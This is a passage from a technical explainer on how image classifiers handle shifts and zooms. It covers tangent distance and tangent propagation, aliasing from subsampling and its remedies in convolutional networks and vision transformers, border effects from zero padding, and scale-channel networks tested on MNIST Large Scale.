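For example, if brightness rises along a smooth ramp by 50 steps per pixel, a shift of 0.4 pixels changes every value by 20. The tangent vector for a shift has the value 50 (up to sign) at every pixel, so 0.4 times that vector cancels the whole difference. The tangent distance is therefore zero, even though the pixel distance is 20 per pixel.

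A sharp edge has no such slope, so Simard and colleagues blurred the digits first, which they call the most important factor in getting good results. On pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel worked best. Less blur shortened the range over which the approximation held, while more blur could close the lower loop of a 5, so that the program classified it as a 6.

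Simard and colleagues shifted a 3 sideways and compared it with ten typical digits. Beyond two pixels, the closest digit by pixel distance was an 8 or a 5, while by tangent distance it was still a 3 at five pixels. They then tested nearest-neighbour classifiers that allowed for seven transformations, including zoom and changes in stroke thickness. On digits from US mail, with 9,709 training pictures, tangent distance cut the error from 5.7% to 2.5%, the same error rate as two members of the team who classified the digits by eye. On another collection, with 60,000 training pictures, it cut the error from 2.4% to 1.1%. A large neural network also reached 1.1% there, and a combination of such networks reached 0.7%. Simard and colleagues concluded that built-in knowledge gives less of an advantage as the training set grows, because more sophisticated methods can learn some of that knowledge from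 the data.

### Where the straight line leaves the orbit

The stripes show how the approximation fails. Suppose blurring has turned them into a smooth wave with the same ten-pixel period. The brightness has no slope at the middle of a dark stripe, so the tangent vector is zero there and the approximation gives no change, however large the zoom. But if that point is 100 pixels from the centre of the image, a five per cent zoom changes it from darkest to lightest.

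Lucas and Kanade, in *An Iterative Image Registration Technique with an Application to Stereo Vision* (1981), found the corresponding limit for a method of aligning two pictures. Their program estimates the shift from the slopes, moves one picture by that amount and repeats. For a sine wave, it converges on the correct shift only if the initial error is less than half a wavelength. Applied to a zoom of a pattern with period p, this gives the condition

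(s − 1)r < p/2

At the edge of a 224-pixel picture, r is 112. The limit there is a zoom of about 0.9% for the finest stripes a pixel grid can hold, which have a period of two pixels. It is about 4.5% for a ten-pixel period and about 45% for a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels. Tangent distance takes only one step of this kind, so it becomes inaccurate before the limit.

This helps explain why the method suited small digits. A ten per cent zoom moves the middle of each side by 0.8 pixels in a 16 by 16 pixel image, which is less than the blur, but by 11 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

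Vasconcelos and Lippman, in *Multiresolution Tangent Distance for Affine-invariant Classification* (1997), tested tangent distance on a photograph of a face. They made 441 versions, with sizes from 70% to 130% of the original and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and measured each version's distance from the original. Tangent distance stayed small only over a narrow range of these changes, and did only slightly better than pixel distance.

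They improved it by having the program match low-resolution copies first, where only broad patterns remain and the limit is looser. The program then starts from that estimate at the next resolution, so only a small error is left to correct. The distance now stayed close to zero for all 441 versions. In face recognition tests on transformed photographs of 40 people, the change raised accuracy by up to 37.8 percentage points. The improvement requires a stored picture to align with the new one, and someone must have specified the family of transformations.

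### Teaching a network the tangent

A neural network does not compare a new picture with stored ones, so it cannot use tangent distance directly. In 1991 Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed to put the same knowledge into training: the derivative of the network's output should be zero when the input undergoes a slight shift, rotation or zoom. The method, called tangent propagation, adds a penalty to the usual training error. For a network with a single score f and one transformation, the penalty is proportional to

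Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ) · Tᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a training picture, Tᵢ is its tangent vector, and ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel. Their product is how fast the score changes as the zoom begins. The network can still respond to changes in other directions, such as those that turn a 3 into an 8.

The method can shorten training considerably. In an artificial task in the 1998 paper, a network learned a function with three flat stretches. With one example per stretch and a penalty on the slope, it converged after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 when it learned from several examples per stretch.

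But tangent propagation penalises the slope of the score only at the training pictures. A score of 1 − (δ/0.05)², where δ is the fractional change in size, has zero slope at δ = 0 and so incurs no penalty, yet it falls from 1 to 0 at a zoom of five per cent. Tangent propagation therefore extends local generalisation a little way in chosen directions.

Suppose that a network could be trusted only on pictures within a root-mean-square difference of 0.0065 from a training picture, the average size of the changes that fooled AlexNet. Covering every size of a centred black disc from radius 50 to radius 100 would then take more than 300 training pictures, even with grey edge pixels. This limit is pessimistic, since most changes of that size are harmless. If the limit were ten times as large, about 30 pictures would cover the sizes, but the smallest disc alone would also need more than 2,000 positions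 in the frame. Real objects also vary in shape, lighting and background, and no training set covers all the combinations this densely. A network that recognises an object after a zoom of a few per cent has therefore usually generalised non-locally in pixel space, although the geometric change is small.

Bengio and Monperrus drew a similar conclusion from shifts in *Non-Local Manifold Tangent Learning* (2004). When a high-contrast picture shifts by one pixel, its edges may hardly overlap with their old positions, so the tangent direction at the shifted picture is already different. A method that pieces the manifold together from local patches needs more examples as the resolution rises, even though the equation for a shift stays the same.

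A small network learned to predict the tangent direction from the picture itself, using 1,000 handwritten digits, each paired with a slightly rotated copy. On new digits, its average error was 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the exact tangent and 1.5 for a method that relied on nearby examples. Although the network had trained only on digits, following its predicted direction in small steps also rotated a letter M. The method based on nearby examples did much worse on the letter.

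## Translation: what convolution promises and subsampling breaks

Translation is the one geometric change that a convolutional network might handle without learning anything. In the 1980s, Fukushima claimed that shifting the input to the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, would leave its final response unchanged because all its layers were convolutional. Azulay and Weiss give a short proof of the part of this claim that is correct.

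Let r(x) be the value of a feature map at position x. If no layer subsamples, shifting the picture by δ shifts the map by δ, so r(x) becomes r(x − δ). This remains true after any number of convolutions, and after non-linear steps that treat each position separately. Global pooling then adds up the map over all positions:

Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x)

The two sums contain the same numbers in a different order, so they are equal. The last layer computes its scores from such sums, so the label stays the same.

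The proof does not depend on the weights or the content of the image, so it holds even for an untrained network given random noise. Azulay and Weiss call this property full translation invariance, as opposed to the partial invariance that a network learns from its training images. Full invariance would be a strong form of non-local generalisation, since even a small shift can move an image far in pixel distance.

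Some networks lack the global pooling that the proof requires. VGG-16, a convolutional network, ends in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position in the last feature maps. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced these layers with global average pooling. On a 160-class subset of ImageNet, this reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05 and the number of trainable weights from 5.2 million to about 82,000. The remaining sensitivity varied periodically with the size of the shift, which Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute to the pooling layers earlier in the network.

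### How stride breaks the proof

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the problem with a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Maximum pooling over successive pairs of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which adds up to 2. If the row moves one pixel to the left and the first value wraps around to the end, the pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Pooling then gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles the total to 4.

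This kind of pooling takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then keeps only every second value. The first step gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which shifts along with the input. The second step breaks this property, because the shift determines which half of the values is kept.

When the input shifts by two places, subsampling with a stride of two keeps the same values and moves them over by one. Exact equivariance therefore holds for shifts that are multiples of the stride. In a deep network the strides multiply. Zhang measured this in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, which halves the resolution five times. Before the first halving, the feature maps shifted exactly with the picture. After it, they did so only for shifts that were multiples of two pixels, and each later halving doubled that number, up to 32. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so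 after the last halving exact equivariance holds only for cyclic shifts that return the picture to its starting position.

Simoncelli and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a system combining convolution with subsampling can be exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of its subsampling factors. InceptionResNetV2 has a total subsampling factor of 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

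### The sampling theorem and shiftable features

Subsampling does not always lose information. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. With a stride of two, the finest ripple in a feature map must therefore take at least four pixels to repeat.

The map 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 repeats every two pixels, which is too fine for subsampling by two to preserve. Keeping every second value gives either 1, 1, 1 or −1, −1, −1, depending on the starting point. The alternating pattern becomes a constant, and a shift of one pixel reverses its sign. This is aliasing, which also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second.

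Simoncelli and colleagues defined a weaker property than equivariance, called shiftability, which can survive subsampling. In Azulay and Weiss's version, a feature is shiftable if interpolation between the kept samples recovers its value at every position:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

The xᵢ are the positions that the stride keeps, and B is a fixed interpolation function that sets how much each sample contributes to the positions around it. By the sampling theorem, a feature has this property if and only if it contains no spatial frequencies too high for the stride to capture.

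Azulay and Weiss prove that shiftable features make the pooled sum invariant again. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The inner sum K is the same for every sample because B has the same shape around each one, so the sum over the kept samples is the full sum divided by K. Shifting the picture adds no finer ripples to the map, so the formula still holds. The shift also leaves the full sum unchanged, so the sum over the kept samples stays the same even if every individual sample changes.

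Suppose a feature detects dogs' noses. If it responds only when a nose is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, its map has a single spike, and subsampling with a stride of two misses the spike half the time. If the response is spread over several pixels, the individual values of the kept samples can change as the nose moves while their total stays the same.

The proof also extends to pictures whose parts move by different amounts, as long as the region each feature responds to, its receptive field, moves as a whole. A slight zoom roughly meets this condition when receptive fields are small, because each small patch mainly shifts. In deep layers, however, a receptive field can span the entire picture, and a zoom moves different parts of it in different directions.

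### Why a blur is not enough

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur before sampling, which removes fine detail. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single bright pixel and a copy shifted by one position. The blur spreads each value over five positions with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and the stride then keeps every second value.

| Step | Original | Its sum | Shifted copy | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
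| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| After sampling | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

The sums still agree after sampling because alternate weights of the blur have equal totals (4 + 4 = 8 and 1 + 6 + 1 = 8), so a bright pixel contributes 8 whichever set of positions the stride keeps.

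The next step is a ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero. Azulay and Weiss treat its bias of 5 here as a threshold, so values below 5 become zero and larger values pass unchanged. The two 4s become zero and the 6 stays, so the sums are 0 and 6. A standard ReLU would subtract the 5 first and give sums of 0 and 1, which also differ.

In a linear system, blurring once would be enough, because no later step could restore the high frequencies it removed. But a ReLU can create new ones, so whether the features remain shiftable depends on the learned weights and biases. A better blur does not solve this. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, note that even after an ideal filter the two sets of samples differ, so the ReLU thresholds them differently.

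### The one-pixel tests

In the 2019 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss measured how often all this matters in practice. They took six ready-trained networks from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, and 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. They changed each picture by one pixel in four ways:

- Crop: they cut a random square from the picture, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
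- Black surround: they shrank the picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224, and moved it by one pixel.
- Filled surround: they did the same, but filled the background with colours continued from the picture's edges.
- Enlargement: they left the small picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101.

The networks' top label changed in about 5–14% of cases with ordinary crops, and much more often with the embedded pictures, up to about 30% of the time. Azulay and Weiss attribute much of this difference to the embedded pictures' unfamiliar size. With the black surround, the probability a network gave its original top label also moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, which suggests that not all the label changes came from near-ties between two labels.

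Azulay and Weiss did not search for a damaging shift, so these numbers do not describe a worst case. Training details also mattered. ResNet50's prediction changed on 14% of crops in the Keras version but only 6% in the PyTorch version.

Azulay and Weiss trained extra output layers, called readouts, on the features of intermediate layers to find where the network loses its invariance. With features from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Accumulated subsampling would produce this rise, but so could the additional non-linear steps behind deeper features, and the readouts do not separate the two causes.

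The feature maps of one shifted picture show the same trend. In VGG-16, the last map was blurred, and its total seemed to stay the same as the picture moved. In two newer networks, the last maps were sharper and responded when the picture was in one position but not at all when it was in another.

### Blurring inside the network

Zhang split maximum pooling into its two steps, taking the maximum at every position and subsampling, and put a blur between them. In the row of eight values, the overlapping maxima were 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring them with the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ and then keeping every second value gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, depending on which values are kept. Both add up to 3, whereas without the blur the totals were 2 and 4. The same idea works for convolutions with a stride. The convolution is computed at every position, and its output is passed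 through the ReLU, blurred and then subsampled.

Zhang measured consistency, the percentage of pictures that get the same label after two random shifts. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the strongest of three blurs raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. On CIFAR-10, a wide blur raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted pictures from 88.1% to 98.1%.

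The blur also helped a little with changes of size. Zhang used short clips in which a picture gradually changes scale. ResNet50's prediction changed between consecutive frames 11.3% of the time without the blur and 9.5% with it.

When Zhang let training adjust the blur, accuracy held but consistency fell, in one case from 98.4% to 97.3%. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but not shift-invariance, so it can reduce that invariance. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) also learns the blur, but uses a separate module to predict the filter's strength at each location, because a blur that suits one part of a picture may remove useful detail in another.

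Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures against a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. Their numerical example shows how this can happen, since the features pass through many more ReLUs after the first blur.

### Networks without subsampling

The most direct fix is to remove the subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy. The one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to translation, even when the test pictures were shrunken copies on a black background, at sizes absent from training. So the guarantee can hold in practice, and on small pictures it need not reduce accuracy.

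Zhang estimates that evaluating a VGG network at every position, without subsampling, would multiply the computation by 4 in the second block of layers, and by 16, 64 and 256 in the next three. Azulay and Weiss considered networks without subsampling infeasible for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Blurring before subsampling adds at most about 12% to the running time on small pictures.

### Choosing the grid by its content

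Chaman and Dokmanić keep the subsampling but change how the network selects which values to keep. With a stride of two, a row of values can be subsampled in two ways, by keeping either the even or the odd positions. An image can be subsampled in four ways, by combining even or odd rows with even or odd columns. An ordinary network always keeps the same set of positions. A one-pixel shift moves the content from one set to another, so the network keeps different content.

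Adaptive polyphase sampling computes the sum of squares for each set of alternating values and keeps the set with the largest sum. In the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the sets are 0, 1, 0, 1, with a sum of 2, and 1, 1, 1, 1, with a sum of 4, so the method picks the second. Shifting the row by one place swaps the positions of the two sets, and the method again picks 1, 1, 1, 1. Because the chosen values are identical before and after the shift, apart from a possible shift among themselves, a ReLU cannot create a difference between them.

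The invariance is exact when shifts are cyclic and the convolutions also wrap around the edges. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained without shifted pictures rose from 80.4% to 100% consistency, and from 64.9% to 67.1% accuracy. The strongest blur reached only 87.9% consistency. On CIFAR-10, the modified networks were perfectly consistent even before training, and they remained so on upside-down pictures, although their accuracy on these fell to about 45%. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) keeps the guarantee but replaces the largest-sum-of-squares rule for choosing a set with one learned during training.

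Adaptive sampling depends on the shifted picture containing exactly the same pixel values. When a camera moves, the content usually shifts by a fraction of a pixel, so the pixel values change. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) applied adaptive sampling to ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Consistency was practically 100% under whole-pixel shifts but 93.2% under half-pixel shifts, where the unmodified network scored 92.0%. This weakness matters for zooming too, because a zoom moves most parts of a picture by fractions of a pixel.

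### Networks without aliasing

Michaeli and colleagues used the sampling theorem to remove aliasing from every layer. They treat each feature map as samples from a smooth wave and design each operation to act on that wave, not just on the samples. In principle, the network then treats a half-pixel shift the same way as a whole-pixel shift.

The difficulty is again the non-linear step. A ReLU puts a sharp corner into the wave, and a corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid can represent it exactly. A polynomial is different. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency:

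cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt)

The network therefore uses a quadratic function with trainable coefficients. It first computes the feature map on a grid 1.5 times as fine, which leaves room for the frequencies the quadratic adds. It then applies the quadratic, filters out everything too fine for the original grid, and returns to that grid. It also uses ideal filters before subsampling, and normalises each layer as a whole instead of position by position.

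The resulting network was 100% consistent under whole-pixel and half-pixel cyclic shifts. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.0%, compared with 82.1% for the original ConvNeXt, and training took 418 hours instead of 84. Michaeli and colleagues also tested both networks on a grid of half-pixel shifts, counting a picture as correct only if the network labelled it correctly under every shift. The original network's accuracy fell to 73.7% on this test, while the alias-free network's stayed at 81.0%.

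Vision transformers have the same problem more severely, because cutting a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) replaces this single stride with several smaller ones, each with its own filter, and leaves out the position codes. Its attention multiplies pairs of features and sums the products over all patches, instead of comparing patches with one another. A shift doesn't change these sums, for the same reason that it doesn't change a global sum.

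On ImageNet, Michaeli and Soudry's small transformer kept its label after 99.5% of random cyclic whole-pixel shifts and 99.4% of half-pixel shifts, compared with 91.4% and 89.8% for the model it was based on. Accuracy was almost the same, at 81.8% and 82.0%. The invariance is only nearly exact, because they kept a standard non-linear function that a finite grid cannot represent exactly.

### How borders reveal position

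Cyclic shifts don't account for the edges of a photograph. A filter at the border needs values from beyond the frame, and most networks supply zeros, which is called zero padding.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use the image border to locate an object. For example, a filter three pixels wide with a single non-zero weight can copy every pixel one place to the left. A bright dot in the rightmost column stays in the image, but a dot in the leftmost column is shifted out of it. Global maximum pooling then gives 1 for the dot on the right and 0 for the dot on the left, so the output depends on position even though the network does no subsampling.

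One such layer affects only the outermost pixels, but many layers together can carry the effect inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to tell whether a small photograph was in the upper left or the lower right of a black picture, and then added wider and wider black margins. ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with margins of 128 pixels. In a 224-by-224 picture, every pixel is within 112 pixels of the border, so features anywhere in the picture can depend on position.

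In another experiment, they tested whether a network would use position when the task did not require it. Each picture contained a red block and a green block, and the label depended only on which was on the left. But in the training set, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. A small network with zero padding scored 99.8% on test pictures that followed this pattern and 8.4% on test pictures that reversed it. The network had mostly learned to use the blocks' vertical position, which could not be detected from its score on the ordinary test set.

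Their remedy is to let the filter extend further beyond the frame, so that every weight is applied to every pixel. The small network then scored 89.7% on both test sets. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, the change raised the consistency of ResNet-34 from 87.6% to 90.1%, and adding Zhang's blur raised it to 91.5%. Removing the position information also helped when training pictures were scarce, raising the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 pictures per class. But Kayhan and van Gemert point out that position can be useful evidence, since sofas tend to be in the lower part of a photograph and the sky in the upper part.

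### Realistic shifts

In a realistic shift, new scenery replaces what leaves the frame. No design can guarantee invariance to all such shifts, because the object itself might leave. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer carries even a small change at the edge further inwards and can amplify it, so the network may lose invariance without any subsampling. When they tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with zero padding and shifted crops, adaptive sampling reached 95.1% consistency instead of 100%, and the unmodified network reached 90.8%.

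Shifman and Weiss tested newer networks on realistic shifts. They resized ImageNet pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 window, and moved the window. They used 1,000 test pictures in which the object stayed inside every possible window, so a missing object could not explain a wrong answer.

Shifman and Weiss counted two kinds of change in a network's output when a picture is shifted. The first is a change in the predicted label. The second is a change in which picture is the closest match among the roughly 1,300 others of the same class. They found the closest match using the network's internal representation, the list of several hundred or more numbers from which it computes the label. The table shows how often at least one single-pixel shift caused each kind of change.

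| Network | Accuracy | Nearest picture changes | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 40.8% | 10.2% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-T | 74.9% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 37.6% | 6.5% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. For about 38% of the test pictures, some one-pixel shift changes the nearest picture, but only about 6.5% have a shift that changes the label. When the shift was chosen at random, the nearest picture changed 15% of the time and the label 2.4% of the time. The gap between nearest picture and label is to be expected, because several of the 1,300 pictures in a class may be almost equally similar to the test picture, and a tiny change in the representation can then put a different one first. The 38% is not a classification error rate, but it matters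 for programs that search by similarity or feed the representation into another system.

The alias-free network's guarantee no longer holds under these conditions, but its label still changed only about a quarter as often as the ordinary ConvNeXt-T's. It was also less accurate than the ConvNeXt-T.

### Choosing the crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss propose a fix that leaves the network unchanged. Before classification, a program scores every possible crop of a certain size and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the picture shifts by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the program will usually pick the same one and the network will receive exactly the same pixels.

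The score can be any function of the pixels inside the crop, and it does not have to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed random pattern, adds up the products, and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number. Another responds to regions that are brighter or darker than their surroundings.

The guarantee comes from counting. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 85 × 85 crops of 140 by 140. The picture and its eight one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87 different crops, of which 83 × 83 occur in all nine versions. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, the program picks the same crop in all nine with probability

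(83/87)² ≈ 0.91

So the output can change for at most about 9% of pictures, whichever network follows. Actual rates were lower because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops.

However, a crop of 140 by 140 contains only 39% of the picture, which lowers accuracy. DINOv2 lost between 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, depending on the score. A large ConvNeXt lost more, falling from 83.5% to 78.9%. Smaller crops give a better guarantee but lower accuracy. The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger shifts, with the bound dropping from 91% to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

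If crops may wrap around the edges, the same method gives complete invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and DINOv2 keeps an accuracy of 83.9% with no further training. But the method works only if the original and the changed picture share a crop that is identical pixel for pixel. A half-pixel shift or a zoom generally leaves no such crop.

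## Scale: why convolution gives no invariance to zoom

A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position but at only one size. When an object grows from 20 pixels across to 40, a three-by-three filter is still three pixels wide, so it spans half as much of the object. Convolution guarantees that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and subsampling breaks that guarantee, but convolution gives no similar guarantee for zoom even without subsampling. A network without subsampling can therefore be perfectly invariant to translation and still fail when the object grows.

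### A bar at two sizes

Two layers are enough to show the problem. The input is a tall bar, two pixels wide and of brightness 1, on a black background. The first layer has two 3×3 filters. Every row of the first filter is (−1, 0, 1), so it responds to left edges, where dark turns to bright. Every row of the second is (1, 0, −1), so it responds to right edges. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Away from the ends of the bar, each filter gives a value of 3 in the two columns around its edge.

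The second layer has a bar detector, also three columns wide. It adds the left-edge value from its left column to the right-edge value from its right column.

| Position of the bar | Left-edge map | Right-edge map | Bar detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns 5–6 | 3 in columns 4 and 5 | 3 in columns 6 and 7 | 6 in columns 5 and 6 |
| Columns 5–8 | 3 in columns 4 and 5 | 3 in columns 8 and 9 | 3 in columns 5 to 8 |

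Both edge filters respond as strongly when the bar is twice as wide, because a sharp edge looks the same at any magnification. But the two edges are now too far apart to fit in the bar detector's three-column window, so the detector's output never exceeds 3. With a threshold of 4, it responds to the narrow bar but not the wide one.

A later layer has a larger receptive field and could detect the wide bar, but it would use its own weights, and examples of narrow bars do not determine what those weights should be. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, conclude that an ordinary convolutional network has a preferred scale, which depends on its filter size, depth and subsampling.

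Global pooling gives invariance to shifts, because a shift leaves the sum over a feature map unchanged, but it does not give invariance to zoom. After a twofold zoom the edges of the bar are twice as long, so the sum over each edge map doubles. Even a feature map that grew with the picture in both dimensions would have four times its original sum. Taking the maximum instead of the sum would solve this problem, but the bar detector would still miss the wide bar.

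Zoom is harder to handle than rotation. A full turn brings a picture back to where it started, so a modest number of angles covers all rotations. But Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) point out in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* that there is no smallest or largest scale, and that resizing a digital picture also changes its resolution.

### Digits over a sixteenfold range of sizes

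Jansson and Lindeberg built the MNIST Large Scale dataset to measure how well networks handle new sizes. They resized the 28 by 28 pixel MNIST images by factors from ½ to 8 and placed each one in a frame of 112 by 112 pixels. At a factor of 4 the resized image exactly fills the frame, and at larger factors part of the digit may lie outside it.

They trained a standard convolutional network on 50,000 digits of a single size, then tested it on 10,000 other digits at all sizes, in steps of about 19%. The network had eight layers of three-by-three filters, four with a stride of two, and a final fully connected layer. They made it this deep because a shallower network's receptive fields would have been too small for the largest digits.

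At the training size, the network did about as well as the others in the study, but its accuracy dropped steeply once the test size differed by more than a factor of √2. The table gives average accuracy over three ranges of test sizes.

| Sizes in training | Tested on ½–1 | Tested on 1–4 | Tested on 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 50.8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 79.9% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 54.4% | 82.6% |
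| 1 to 4 | 88.2% | 99.1% | 74.0% |

Guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so after training on 50,000 digits of size 1, the network was hardly better than chance on sizes 4–8. Some of the higher averages overstate generalisation to new sizes because they include the training size. The 88.3% in the first row, for example, covers sizes from 1 down to ½.

Missing parts of the large digits cannot explain these failures. The network trained at size 4 did just as badly on sizes ½–1, where every digit is complete. Other networks in the study also reached over 90% accuracy on the same large digits after training only at size 1.

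In the last row of the table, the training digits varied in size from 1 to 4. Accuracy rose to 99.1% inside that range, but on sizes 4–8 it was 74.0%, lower than the 82.6% the network reached after training at size 4 alone. One possible reason is that the 50,000 training digits were spread over the whole range, so few were close to size 4.

Jansson and Lindeberg also trained the network on sizes 1–2 and on sizes 2–4, and again found no improvement outside the training range. A network can learn that a small seven and a medium seven are the same digit without learning a rule about size that extends to large sevens. As with the trucks, the rule it learns fits the training data but fails further along the orbit.

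### One network applied at every size

Convolution handles translation by applying the same filter at every position. A scale-channel network applies the same idea to zoom by making several resized copies of the picture and running the same network, with the same weights, on each. Each copy, together with its run of the network, is called a scale channel.

Let xₛ be the picture x enlarged by a factor s about its centre, so that xₛ(u) = x(u/s). Let φ(x) be the score that the shared network gives to one label, such as "seven". The scale-channel network takes the highest score over all channels:

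Λ(x) = max over s of φ(xₛ)

Now suppose that the picture was already enlarged by a factor t. The channel that enlarges by s then works on the original picture enlarged by st, so

Λ(xₜ) = max over s of φ(xₛₜ) = Λ(x)

The last step holds because st takes every positive value when s does. The zoom only moves each score to a different channel, which is a form of equivariance. The maximum does not depend on which channel has the highest score, so it stays the same. The average would work too. As with translation, the proof does not depend on the weights or on what the picture shows.

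A real network has only a few channels. The scores below are made up to show what happens when a digit doubles in size.

| Enlargement in the channel | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the original digit | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for the doubled digit | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | ? |

All the scores move one channel to the left, and the highest is still 7. The question mark marks the score for the original digit enlarged eightfold, which no channel had computed before.

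### Resizing the filters instead

A network can also leave the picture alone and resize its filters. Let h be a filter, and let hₛ(u) = h(u/s)/s² be the same filter enlarged by s, with its weights divided by s² to make up for the larger area. Treating the picture as continuous, the result of the enlarged filter at position u is

(x ∗ hₛ)(u) = ∫ x(u − v) h(v/s) s⁻² dv

Substituting v = sw gives dv = s² dw, so the two factors of s² cancel:

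(x ∗ hₛ)(u) = ∫ x(u − sw) h(w) dw

The picture shrunk by a factor of s has the value x(sp) at position p. Since u − sw = s(u/s − w), the integral equals the output of the original filter h at position u/s of the shrunken picture.

A filter twice as wide, applied to the original picture, gives the same values as the original filter applied to a half-size picture. Jansson and Lindeberg note that this also holds for networks with many layers. On a pixel grid the equivalence is only approximate, because resizing requires interpolation.

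The same relation describes how an ordinary network fails. Doubling the size of the picture while keeping the filter has the same effect as halving the filter while keeping the picture, apart from the size of the resulting map. Training adjusted the later layers to the outputs of the original filter, but they now receive what are in effect the outputs of a filter half the size.

### Why the channels need pooling

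Running a network at many sizes does not guarantee invariance, because invariance also depends on how the network combines the channels. Jansson and Lindeberg compared several methods on MNIST Large Scale.

In their main design, every channel keeps a window of the same pixel size from the centre of its copy, so an enlarged copy shows a small central area in fine detail and a shrunken copy shows a wide area coarsely. They call this design foveated, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Two versions took the average or the maximum over 17 channels. A third version put the channels' outputs side by side (concatenation) and passed them to a fully connected layer with separate weights for each channel.

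A fourth network moved its window across each resized copy and took the highest score across all positions and channels. The table shows the average results of training at a single size (1, 2 or 4).

| Network | Tested on ½–1 | Tested on 1–4 | Tested on 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over channels | 99.0% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Maximum over channels | 99.1% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Moving window, maximum | 94.4% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
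| Concatenated channels | 35.2% | 59.0% | 36.6% |
| Standard network | 42.5% | 61.7% | 40.2% |

For networks that pooled over foveated channels, results on sizes 1–4 differed by less than 0.2 percentage points whether they were trained at size 1, 2 or 4. These networks were also smaller than the standard one, with about 70,000 weights compared with 90,000.

Concatenation did no better than the standard network, although its channels were just as equivariant. When all the training digits have the same size, only some channels carry useful information. The weights for the other channels can take almost any value without affecting the training error, but a digit of a new size activates those channels. Adding more channels made the results worse, so the figures in the table are for a version with only three.

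The fully connected layer could represent the rule, since equal weights for all channels would amount to averaging them, but training on digits of one size does not favour those weights. After training on sizes 1–4, concatenation reached 99.3% on that range.

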